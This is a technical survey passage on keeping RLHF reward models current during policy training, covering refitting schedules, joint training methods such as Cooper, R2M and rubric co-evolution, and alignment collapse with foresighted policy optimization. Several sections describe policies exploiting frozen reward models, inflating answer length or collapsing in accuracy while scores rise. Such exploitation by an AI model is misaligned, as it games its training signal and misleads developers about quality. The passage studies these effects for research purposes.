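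An ablation with Pythia 1B shows that much of this improvement didn't require a new reward model:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the critic and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference, which changes the policy's training but keeps the original reward model, accounts for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gain. The remaining 4.2 points may come from refitting, but each figure is from a single run, and PPO's results varied by a few points between seeds. No run refitted the reward model without weighting, so the experiment can't separate the effect of weighting from that of retraining.

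One might expect a moved reference to work simply by weakening the KL penalty. If each round reached its exact optimum with the same reward model, it would multiply the previous policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), apart from a normalizing constant. After i rounds, the policy would be proportional to:

π_ref(y|x) × exp(i × r(x, y)/β)

This is the best policy for the original reference with a penalty of β/i. But lowering β from the start, though it improved PPO, did not match the full method.

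In a 2026 follow-up, Ackermann and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and updated the reference policy during GRPO training. On summarization, the win rate rose from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for Pythia 1B, from 68.5 to 76.4 percent for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1 to 70.2 percent for Qwen2.5 0.5B, but stayed at about 82 percent for Qwen2.5 1.5B. On AlpacaFarm, updating the reference policy slightly helped the smallest of three Qwen models, but the largest had a win rate of 49.2 percent instead of 52.8 percent. The training setup differed from the 2025 experiments, so the 78.1 percent isn't directly comparable with the 73.6 percent for refitting the reward model.

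Lowering β didn't reproduce these gains either. Ackermann and colleagues attribute them to how training proceeds after each reset. At first, the gradients grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradients shrank and the fixed reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. In their account, resets steer the policy away from narrow peaks in the reward, much as their penalty on large gradients does.

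### Labels generated from the policy's answers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) refits the reward model once, using the trained policy's answers but no new human labels. It then retrains the policy, starting from the supervised model.

In the more successful of the method's two versions, the policy writes ten answers to each prompt, and a smaller language model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, its highest-scoring answer becomes the winner of a new pair, and a random answer from outside the group becomes the loser. The reward model then trains on these synthetic pairs and the original human ones.

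This treats agreement among the policy's answers as a sign of quality, which makes more sense for some prompts than for others. The method accepted a question about why the sky is blue, where six of the ten answers agreed, and rejected one about what fruit to add to a fruit salad, where only two did. The synthetic labels matched a simulated annotator's 59 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the original reward model ranked two sampled answers. The chosen answers were also longer, averaging 510 characters against 449, so the new pairs could reinforce a preference for length.

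The other version creates no labels and instead trains the reward model to represent two answers to the same prompt only by what they have in common. This is an odd goal for a model meant to distinguish between such answers, although the same loss also includes human-labeled pairs, which still train it to do so.

Lang and colleagues tested both versions on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The table shows win rates against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

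| Test and judge | PPO | Shared representations | Synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, simulated judge | 46.8% | 49.1% | 50.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, human judges | 55.1% | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| LLMBar, simulated judge | 47.5% | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| Vicuna, simulated judge | 57.5% | 61.3% | 62.5% |

The improvements are consistent but small. AlpacaFarm has 805 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of nearly two points, and the other two tests have 100 prompts or fewer.

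Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the synthetic-label version, and it did worse than PPO in three of four tests. On summarization, it scored 57.1 percent with Pythia 1B, against 62.9 percent for PPO, and 72.8 percent with Qwen2.5, against 80.5 percent for PPO. On chat, it beat PPO with Pythia, 23.6 to 21.3 percent, but lost with Qwen2.5, 60.8 to 66.1 percent. The Pythia summarization result varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, and PPO trained on 50 percent more samples. Still, agreement may be a poor guide for summaries, since two good summaries of a post can stress different details.

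### Refitting on the most relevant stored pairs

Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, keep the human labels but use only the pairs most similar to what the policy now writes. They pause training and have the policy answer the prompts in the stored dataset. A separate network converts each answer into a list of numbers that captures its style, and they use these numbers to measure how close the policy's answer is to the stored preferred and rejected answers. They then train the reward model on the 2,000 closest pairs.

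This resembles importance weighting with weights of 1 and 0, but uses similarity of style instead of probability. A close winner reinforces something the policy already does well, and a close loser discourages something it does badly. The experiment compared four ways of choosing the pairs over two rounds, with a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 policy. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 1,000 comparisons for each result below.

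| How the pairs were chosen | Against PPO with 2,000 random pairs (round 1, round 2) | Against PPO with 75,000 pairs (round 1, round 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to both winner and loser | 54%, 55% | 38%, 41% |
| Half close to winner, half to loser | 50%, 53% | 36%, 55% |
| Close to loser | 53%, 57% | 37%, 55% |
| Close to winner | 56%, 59% | 40%, 41% |

Choosing relevant pairs was usually better than choosing the same number at random. The method lost six of eight comparisons against PPO with all 75,000 pairs, and the two wins look doubtful. In the second row, the win rate rose in one round by 19 points against the stronger opponent but by only 3 against the weaker one, which left the policy doing better against the stronger opponent. Krishna and Sahoo say the method still needs testing on larger models and with human preferences.

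### How often to refit

When each refit brings new labels, shorter rounds should help because the labeled answers are closer to the current policy's. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared collecting all labels on the starting policy's answers with collecting them in rounds of 25,600. They used 9-billion-parameter Gemma models and simulated human choices. Collecting in rounds worked much better, and they state that the advantage grows as rounds get shorter.

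Retraining both models from scratch each round on all the labels gathered so far also increases computation. With K rounds of equal size, the reward model processes (K + 1)/2 times as many labels as in a single fit. For 200,000 labels, rounds of 25,600 mean about eight refits and 4.5 times as many labels processed. Halving the round size would raise that to 8.5 times. Asghari and colleagues avoid this extra computation by updating both models a little with each batch.

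Without new labels, Ackermann and colleagues found the opposite. Refitting every 100,000 samples gave a better final policy than refitting more often, and refitting every 10,000 was much worse. Shorter rounds did better only early in training. This is probably because PPO's critic started over at each refit and stayed inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples. GRPO has no critic, but long rounds may still be better if the KL reference moves, since the gradients shrank only after the reward had leveled off.

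Each refit took 52 minutes, including 10 to compute the weights, compared with 169 minutes for a round of policy training on the same eight GPUs. If no new labels are collected, the main drawback of frequent refitting is therefore that it disrupts the policy's training.

### What to keep from earlier rounds

A reward model fitted only to recent answers can forget what it learned from older ones. In the earlier example of a misspecified reward model, people prefer answers of 200 or 300 words to answers of 100 or 400, but the model's score can only rise or fall steadily with length. If the policy now writes 300 or 400 words, refitting on labels for those answers makes the score fall with length. The policy then shortens its answers, and the model wrongly scores 100 words above 200. The next refit would reverse the slope, and the cycle could repeat.

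Keeping the old labels doesn't solve this for a reward model that is linear in answer length. With equal numbers of short and long pairs, the best slope is zero, so the policy gets the same reward at every length. A more flexible model can learn that very short and very long answers are both worse, but it needs both the old and new labels to do so.

Wolf and colleagues found that keeping every label worked best. But by the fourth round that meant 4,000 labels instead of 1,000, so the advantage may come mostly from having more data. When they sampled 1,000 labels from all the rounds, the result was only slightly better than using the newest labels alone.

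Keeping the old reward models was less useful than keeping all the labels. When the models had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of all those trained so far did no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, both averaging the scores and taking the lowest score for each answer nearly matched keeping all the labels by the fourth round.

Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round didn't recover once they had overoptimized, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final policies led to steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

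The formula for the best policy suggests why old mistakes can persist. If the policy continues from the previous round and the KL reference moves with it, the ideal policy after three rounds is proportional to:

π_ref(y|x) × exp((r₁(x, y) + r₂(x, y) + r₃(x, y))/β)

If each round continues from the previous policy and uses it as the reference, the first reward model's errors still count as much as the third's. If the policy restarts and the reference stays fixed, only the third reward model, r₃, remains in the formula. Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless got good results by continuing from the previous policy, perhaps because their much stronger KL penalty kept each round from going badly wrong. Restarting is safer when an earlier round may already have overoptimized, but it discards the compute used to train the previous policy.

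## Updating both models in the same training loop

A reward model can fall behind the policy between refits. Joint methods shorten that delay to a single training step, in which the policy generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the program updates both models before drawing the next batch. People can rarely label answers that quickly, so the reward model needs another source of correction, and joint methods differ mainly in which source they use.

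### Answers that a program can check

For math problems, a program can compare the policy's final answer with an answer key. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, use such a checker to keep a reward model up to date. One training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem. The reward model reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns a score.
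2. GRPO updates the policy with these scores.
3. The checker, Math-Verify, marks the answers whose final result matches the reference, and the program picks one of them at random.
4. An assistant language model rewrites that answer so that it ends in a wrong result. If the checker doesn't reject the rewritten answer, the assistant tries again.
5. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. A problem that yields no valid pair is skipped.

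It may seem simpler to reward the policy with the checker's verdict and do without a reward model. The checker, however, often fails to find a correct result in an unexpected format. On a benchmark of 1,098 math answers, its verdicts were:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 345 | 204 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 534 |

The checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 345/360, or 96 percent. Its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts, is 345/549, or 63 percent. Low recall is a serious fault in a reward, because it penalizes the policy for more than a third of its correct answers. It matters much less for choosing training pairs, since one accepted answer per problem is enough. If the policy writes four correct answers and the checker misses each independently with probability 0.37, it misses all four only 2 percent of the time,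 and the problem is then skipped. A false acceptance does more damage, because it puts a wrong answer on the winning side of a pair. The losing answers don't come from the checker's rejections, because 28 percent of those were correct.

The 96 percent figure depends on half of the benchmark's answers being correct. With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 72 percent on problems that the policy solves only a tenth of the time, so the labels are least reliable on hard problems.

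The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores in the paper. For Qwen, the paper reports different averages in two rows, 54.9 before training and 38.9 for the fixed reward model.

| Source of the policy's reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Checker only | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
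| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

When the policy trained against a fixed reward model, the reward model's scores jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 while the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark collapsed. Under Cooper, which updates both models, the scores stayed near 0.5. Cooper's updates barely changed the reward model's accuracy on the benchmark of stored answers, which went from 89.4 percent to about 89.7 percent. That benchmark therefore could not show that the fixed version was open to exploitation and the updated one was not.

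Cooper's gain over the checker alone was 0.54 points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama, which could be chance variation between training runs. This comparison matters more to a developer because Cooper needs the checker anyway. The experiment gives strong evidence that updating a reward model can prevent a collapse, but little evidence that a reward model is worth having when a checker is available.

PRIME, a 2025 method, also relies on checked answers but gives the policy a score for every token. Its reward model has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, so each token's log-ratio is its score, and training the model requires only a verdict on the final answer. PRIME alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy. It does badly on tasks without a clear right answer. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to train two Qwen policies on general instructions.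 The policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell, one from 15.4 to 12.2 percent and the other from 50.0 to 43.4 percent.

### Expert demonstrations

Where no program can check an answer, examples written by experts can take its place. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward function r to demonstrations and preference pairs together. They look for the r that maximizes:

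w × (log-probability of the demonstrations under π_r) + (log-probability of the preference labels under r)

Here π_r is the best policy for r, and w sets the weight of the demonstrations.

The second term doesn't involve the policy. If w is zero, the problem therefore splits into ordinary two-stage training, where a single reward-model fit is enough. The demonstrations are what make a loop necessary. From the formula for the best policy, the gradient of the log-probability of an expert's answer y* with respect to the reward model's weights is:

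(1/β) × [∇r(x, y*) − average of ∇r(x, y) over answers y drawn from π_r]

Each step raises the reward of the expert's answer and lowers the average reward of the policy's current answers. This requires new samples from the policy, and the policy must keep adapting as the reward changes.

In the three-answer example with β = 1, the best policy for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 writes the answers 18, 29 and 53 percent of the time. If an expert writes the second answer, the update changes the rewards in proportion to −0.18, +0.71 and −0.53. Over many demonstrations, the changes average to zero once the policy writes each answer as often as the experts do.

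The joint training method of Li and colleagues treats experts as if they sampled their answers from the best policy. If experts always wrote the same answer to a prompt, the demonstrations alone would push that answer's reward up without limit, and only the preference pairs would hold it back. Li and colleagues report that their method beat existing ones by large margins, especially when one kind of data was scarce or poor. They also warn that joint training may need much more computing.

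### An experiment on answer length

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) directly tested what happens when the reward stops adapting. Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) infers a reward from observed behavior. Although the title refers to imitating humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, which were 4,000 answers for adult or child users.

The reward model is deliberately simple and represents each answer with eight numbers, including its length, its topics, and helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from another language model. A classifier uses these features, their squares and their products to estimate the probability that an answer is a demonstration rather than one generated by the policy. The logarithm of that probability is the reward. As the policy changes, the program refits the classifier on a mixture of the original data and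 recent answers.

The researchers first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on the demonstrations, then trained it using either a frozen or a regularly refitted classifier as the reward. The initial classifier gave positive weights to length and length squared, so it tended to score longer answers as more like expert work, with no upper limit. With the frozen classifier, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then, the classifier scored a policy answer above a demonstration about 92 percent of the time. With refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens, and the classifier could barely tell them from demonstrations.

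The table shows win rates against the original Qwen model, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash and excluding ties. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations alone reached 79.0 percent.

| Classifier | Length included as a feature | Length left out |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Refitted during training | 85.8% | 84.6% |

Refitting was essential when the reward included length and made almost no difference when it didn't. Removing one exploitable feature from a frozen reward worked nearly as well as updating the reward throughout training. That is practical when a reward has eight named features, but a neural reward model has no such list, so a developer may not know which feature to remove.

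The benefit also varied with the setting. Without the initial fine-tuning, answers did not grow comparably longer under the frozen reward. For a 4-billion-parameter Gemma policy, joint training after fine-tuning reached 61.8 percent, while maximizing the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings reached 75.9 percent. Demonstrations also limit how much the policy can improve, because the classifier's training signal weakens as the policy's answers become more like the demonstrations.

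### The policy's own signals

Some joint methods use no new information about answer quality from outside the loop. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, R2M, which gives an ordinary reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy uses to predict its next token. An added attention block combines these hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the answer, and the hidden states' influence grows during training.

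After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group as a preference pair. It then updates only the attention block and the scoring layer. As the policy's answers grow more alike, their scores tend to become nearly equal, so an extra loss term widens the differences between scores in a group.

Here the reward model is trained on its own labels. The answer it already scores higher is labeled the winner, so the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the two scores further apart whether or not the ranking is right. Any improvement in accuracy must come from how the update generalizes or from the hidden states.

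The table shows results with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the mean of the others in its group. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
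| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating the scoring layer on its own labels improved results on chat but made them much worse on summaries. Adding hidden states without training the new parts worsened results on both. Combining the two changes worked best and raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out chat pairs from 72.3 percent to 77.4 percent with one policy and 78.6 percent with another. Perhaps the hidden states provide a second assessment of each answer, with errors that partly differ from the reward model's.

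Some of R2M's gain comes simply from widening the differences between scores. With only the term that widens them and no Bradley–Terry loss, Llama still reached 31.5 percent, about halfway between the results for the fixed reward model and full R2M. Unlike standard GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, so wider differences produce larger policy updates. Larger updates can't explain the whole gain, because R2M helped with GRPO too. The ablations also don't show whether the hidden states need to be current, because none of them used states from a frozen copy of the starting policy.

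Wang and colleagues' method, SAVE, labels answers by comparing their scores with an expected score. A second output on the reward model predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. Answers that score well above this prediction become positive examples, and those that score well below it become negative ones. Early in training, SAVE discards answers that score close to the prediction, but it gradually includes more of them. The reward model then learns to score the positive examples further above the prediction and the negative ones further below it.

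SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy across six reward-model benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3 percent. Further training on stored preference pairs reached 76.4 percent. Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, as R2M does but without hidden states, reached 76.1 percent, which supports the view that those labels add little by themselves. Self-training was also fragile, as accuracy dropped to 68.6 percent when Wang and colleagues replaced the learned prediction with the group's actual average score.

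They then compared the length-adjusted win rates of three policies on AlpacaEval 2: one trained against the original reward model, one trained jointly with SAVE, and one started afresh and trained against SAVE's finished reward model.

| Policy | Original reward model | Joint training | Finished reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 17.9% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.7% | 53.3% | 54.2% |

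The fresh policies did best, so the loop's main benefit seems to have been a better reward model, which a developer could then use in ordinary two-stage training. However, without the length adjustment, joint training lowered the smaller policy's win rate from 24.4 to 21.6 percent.

Self-rewarding language models, introduced in 2024, take joint updating furthest by using one network as both policy and judge. The network writes several answers, grades them, and trains on the resulting preference pairs with DPO before the next round. Because the policy and judge share all their weights, every policy update also changes the judge. This is meant to improve the network in both roles, but any bias in its grading enters its next training set.

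### Changing written criteria instead of weights

A scorer can also change without any change to a network's weights, if the reward comes from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria like the ones Yang and colleagues used for medical questions. Each prompt has its own rubric, faults can carry negative points, and the score is:

(points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive point values)

When the scorer uses a rubric, updating it can mean adding a criterion. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a prompt asking how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say so and get full marks, though one adds a needless remark about solubility in acid. A new criterion worth 3 points for leaving out irrelevant detail would lower the score of the answer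 with the remark to 9/12, or 0.75.

Fixed rubrics miss some faults because their authors mostly describe what a good answer contains and can't foresee every trick the policy will learn, such as calling its own advice the most relevant. Rezaei and colleagues therefore look for new criteria at every training step. The current policy and an earlier version each write eight answers to a prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into criteria with point values. After deduplication, about eight new criteria join the rubric before the policy update.

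They also prove a bound on the resulting error. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the distance between the true policy gradient and the one used in training is at most:

√(average of ‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²) × (total absolute weight of the missing criteria)

Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this bound. The result doesn't cover criteria that o3-mini gets wrong, which would add errors of their own.

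The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. The last three rows of the table start from the human-written rubrics and add further criteria.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| + the same general criteria for every prompt | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
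| + criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| + criteria drawn from pairs during training | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The gain of more than 8 points over human-written rubrics on AlpacaEval was the largest on any public benchmark. It fell to 2.4 points after adjusting for length, and the new criteria then barely beat a fixed list of general ones. A version that compared the policy with its starting point instead of the previous step had a slightly higher length-adjusted score, at 31.5 percent. The Arena-Hard results are better evidence that writing criteria during training helps.

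### Training the model that writes the criteria

Rezaei and colleagues' method never updates o3-mini, whereas *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. The rubric writer and the policy share a base model, but each has its own small set of added weights. At each step, the policy writes several answers and the rubric writer produces several rubrics. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer under every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

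The rubric writer's reward has four equal parts:

- how widely its rubric spreads the scores of the policy's answers
- how different its criteria are from one another
- how closely they resemble a reference rubric written in advance
- how much an answer improves, by the reference rubric, when the policy revises it using the new one

The last two parts connect the rubric writer to standards that training can't change. Ding and colleagues also tested a version without reference rubrics, which dropped the third part and measured improvement by the new rubric itself. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained on medical questions from HealthBench. RaR-Medicine contains other medical questions, and FollowBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

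| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.8% | 45.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| EvoRubrics without reference rubrics | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

Without the reference rubrics, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench but fell about four points below its starting level on each of the other two tests. Training with fixed reference rubrics alone had a similar side effect. Only combining changing rubrics with a fixed reference improved scores on all three tests. With the rubric writer frozen at its starting point, the policy still did better than with the fixed reference rubrics but worse than with full EvoRubrics. Some of the benefit therefore came from having a model write the rubrics, and some from continuing to train that model.

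These figures come from single runs, and the same judge scored the answers in training and on HealthBench, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the lead over fixed rubrics on HealthBench was smaller, 42.3 percent against 38.3 percent. Ding and colleagues also ran Rezaei and colleagues' method, which did worse than fixed rubrics at both sizes, scoring 37.7 percent with the larger policy and 8.0 percent with the smaller one.

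### Keeping the criteria useful and honest

A rubric that gives every answer the same score teaches the policy nothing, so methods of this kind reward criteria that separate the answers. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) shows why that isn't enough. Its rubric writer reads the policy's current answers before choosing criteria. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion earns:

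v × (1 − v)

With eight answers, a criterion that four of them meet earns the maximum reward of 0.25, and one that all eight meet earns nothing. Swapping yes and no leaves the formula unchanged, so "answers the question" and "fails to answer the question" always earn the same reward. The reward therefore favors criteria that separate the answers, regardless of which group is better.

To teach the rubric writer which answers are better, DynamicRubric uses a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt. The rubric writer sees only the policy's answers, but its criteria must also rank the seven stored answers correctly. The resulting evaluator averaged 58.1 percent accuracy across six benchmarks, compared with 56.9 percent without the ranked answers and 52.7 percent without the reward for separation. The ranked data contributed surprisingly little, perhaps because an already trained language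 model seldom proposes criteria that reward bad answers.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, this method raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 38.5 to 67.1 percent. Training with fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model raised it to 58.5 percent. The larger model wrote its rubrics without seeing any answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continued updating. In a second round that does isolate it, the researchers continued training the improved policy with either the previous rubric writer or one updated on the policy's latest answers. The updated one led to larger gains on all four writing benchmarks. Tencent now uses a model trained this way for all AI answers in WeChat Search. The company reports significant gains in search volume and time spent but withholds the figures.

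Updating both models on a fixed schedule can waste much of the training. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one 8-billion-parameter network to act as both policy and rubric writer, in alternating phases of fixed length. At five checkpoints, they sampled groups of answers to 100 prompts. In between 27 and 44 percent of the groups, every answer got the same score, which makes every advantage in the group zero. The share was highest at the last checkpoint, even though the rubrics were better formed than at the start.

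The RACE method first checks whether answers with tied or nearly tied scores differ in content. If the answers are nearly the same, it skips the group. If they differ, it attributes the tie to the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for the next phase of rubric training, which begins when high, nearly equal scores persist across batches. RACE beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks tested. But no outside label shows which answer in a stored pair is better. When all the scores in a group are exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule makes an arbitrary choice, and the rubric writer is rewarded for criteria that agree with it.

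## How joint training can reinforce its own errors

When the reward model keeps learning from the policy's answers, the policy in effect determines the reward model's training data. A mistake that both models share can then persist or grow.

Joint training reinforces its own errors most directly when the reward model labels its own training pairs, as in R2M, because each new label can reinforce whatever the model already overrates. True labels make this reinforcement less likely but don't rule it out.

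### An error that true labels don't correct

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, prove this for a simple case. An answer is a list of numbers y, and the reward model scores it as w · y, with one weight for each number. In each round, the policy finds the answer that maximizes w · y − (β/2)‖y‖², where the second term plays the role of the KL penalty. The solution is y = w/β, so the answer has the same proportions as the weights. The reward model then learns from the answer's true value, U(y). Leaving out a small decay term, the update is:

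change in w = η × (U(y) − w · y) × y

Here η is the learning rate. Because y is a multiple of w, the update scales all the weights by the same factor, so their proportions never change.

Suppose the two numbers measure substance and padding. The ideal answer has 2 units of substance and no padding, and its true value is 10. Any other answer has a true value of 10 × exp(−0.3 × d²), where d is its distance from the ideal. β is 0.2, and the reward model starts with a weight of 0.4 on substance and 0.3 on padding.

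| | First round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Substance in the policy's answer | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Padding in the policy's answer | 1.50 | 2.06 |
| Reward model's score for it | 1.25 | 2.36 |
| Its true value | 5.09 | 2.36 |
| Reward model's score for the ideal answer | 0.80 | 1.10 |

The first answer's true value is higher than its score, so the update raises both weights, including the one on padding. The policy then writes more of what both weights reward. Training settles when the score of the policy's answer matches its true value. At that point the reward model gets no other answers to train on, so it has no error left to learn from, even though it scores the ideal answer at 1.10 instead of 10.

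Every label in this example is correct and fresh, but they all concern answers with the same mix of substance and padding. If the reward model were also trained on one label for the unpadded answer, its weight on padding would become negative. It would still reward too much substance, because a linear score can't represent a peak.

### The parameter-steering term

Gauthier and colleagues describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with weights θ, is the leader. The reward model follows by taking the weights φ*(θ) that minimize its loss on the policy's current answers. If J is the policy's usual objective, the expected reward minus the KL penalty, a change in θ affects it in two ways:

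total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the parameter-steering term, measures how a change in the policy's answers would alter the reward model's next weights and, through them, the policy's reward. Standard algorithms such as PPO omit this second term, even when the developer refits the reward model after every round.

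The steering term turns out to have the same form as an ordinary policy gradient. Including it is therefore equivalent to giving each answer an adjusted reward:

r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

I(x, y) is the answer's influence function, the direction in which the reward model's weights would move if this answer counted slightly more in training. The vector g is the direction of weight change that would raise the average score of the policy's answers fastest. An answer gets a bonus if training the reward model on it would raise the policy's future scores, and a penalty if it would lower them.

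With true labels, training the reward model on an overrated answer lowers that answer's score, and training it on an underrated one raises it. So as far as an answer's own score goes, the term penalizes overrated answers and rewards underrated ones, although it may look like an incentive to manipulate the reward model.

There is also a more general reason to expect the term to help. Suppose the reward model minimizes its squared error on the policy's answers and can add a constant to every score. Its average score for those answers must then equal their average true value, since otherwise a different constant would reduce the error. A policy that maximizes its score after the refit therefore maximizes true value, apart from the KL penalty. In the padding example, such a policy would choose about 1.94 units of substance and no padding, for a true value of 9.99.

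The argument is weaker for preference pairs, which don't determine the constant. It also fails if the reward model labels its own data, because the term would then reward answers that inflate future scores.

Without the steering term, training can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. The policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those answers reinforces the errors behind the high scores. Their informal account also allows for a milder version, in which the reward model stops overrating each kind of answer only after the policy has moved on to another.

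### Foresighted policy optimization

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's objective, with a coefficient γ that sets its strength. It comes in three versions:

| Version | Needs true preferences to score an answer | Practical for large models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | No |
| Relaxed | Yes | Yes |
| Lookahead | No | Yes |

The exact version has to invert a matrix with one row and one column for every weight in the reward model. For a model with 70 million weights, that matrix has about 5 × 10^15 entries.

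The relaxed version avoids the matrix by considering only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. When the policy's answer y competes with a reference answer y′, the correction is:

−δ × (∇r(x, y) · ∇[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])

The gradients are with respect to the reward model's weights. δ is the reward model's predicted probability that y wins, minus the true probability. If the prediction is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.6, δ is 0.3 and the answer normally gets a penalty. If the true probability is instead 0.95, δ is −0.05 and the answer gets a small bonus.

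The lookahead version estimates δ from the reward model's latest update. If that update reduced y's lead over y′, the method treats the earlier lead as too large. It can choose between answers without true preferences, although training the reward model still requires labels.

Both practical versions leave out how training on one answer changes the scores of others. In the earlier example, that effect spread the credit for substance to padding. Without it, the methods mainly penalize overrated answers, which anyone with access to true preferences could do without the theory of steering.

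In a simulation where each answer was ten numbers and the reward model was a small neural network, the relaxed version of FPO reached the ideal answer. Ordinary retraining approached it at first and then drifted away. The comparison gives FPO an advantage, because its relaxed correction contains the true value U, which the policy could use directly. The ordinary policy learned about U only through the reward model.

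### The experiment with a language model

Gauthier and colleagues also tried FPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds, with one prompt per round. In each round, the policy generated eight answers of at most 32 tokens. Standard training picked the answer with the highest reward-model score, while FPO added its correction before picking. The policy then trained to imitate the chosen answer, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer. A frozen copy of the starting language model was the preference oracle, the source of the "true" preferences.

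Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the results on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

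The lookahead result is the most relevant one to a developer without an oracle, but it is weak. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the win rate to 52.5 percent. Each method also had only one training run.

The relaxed version's lead is much too large to be explained by chance in the judging. Its cause is unclear because the method queried the oracle about all eight candidates, while standard selection never used the oracle. A fairer baseline would pick the candidate the oracle rates highest.

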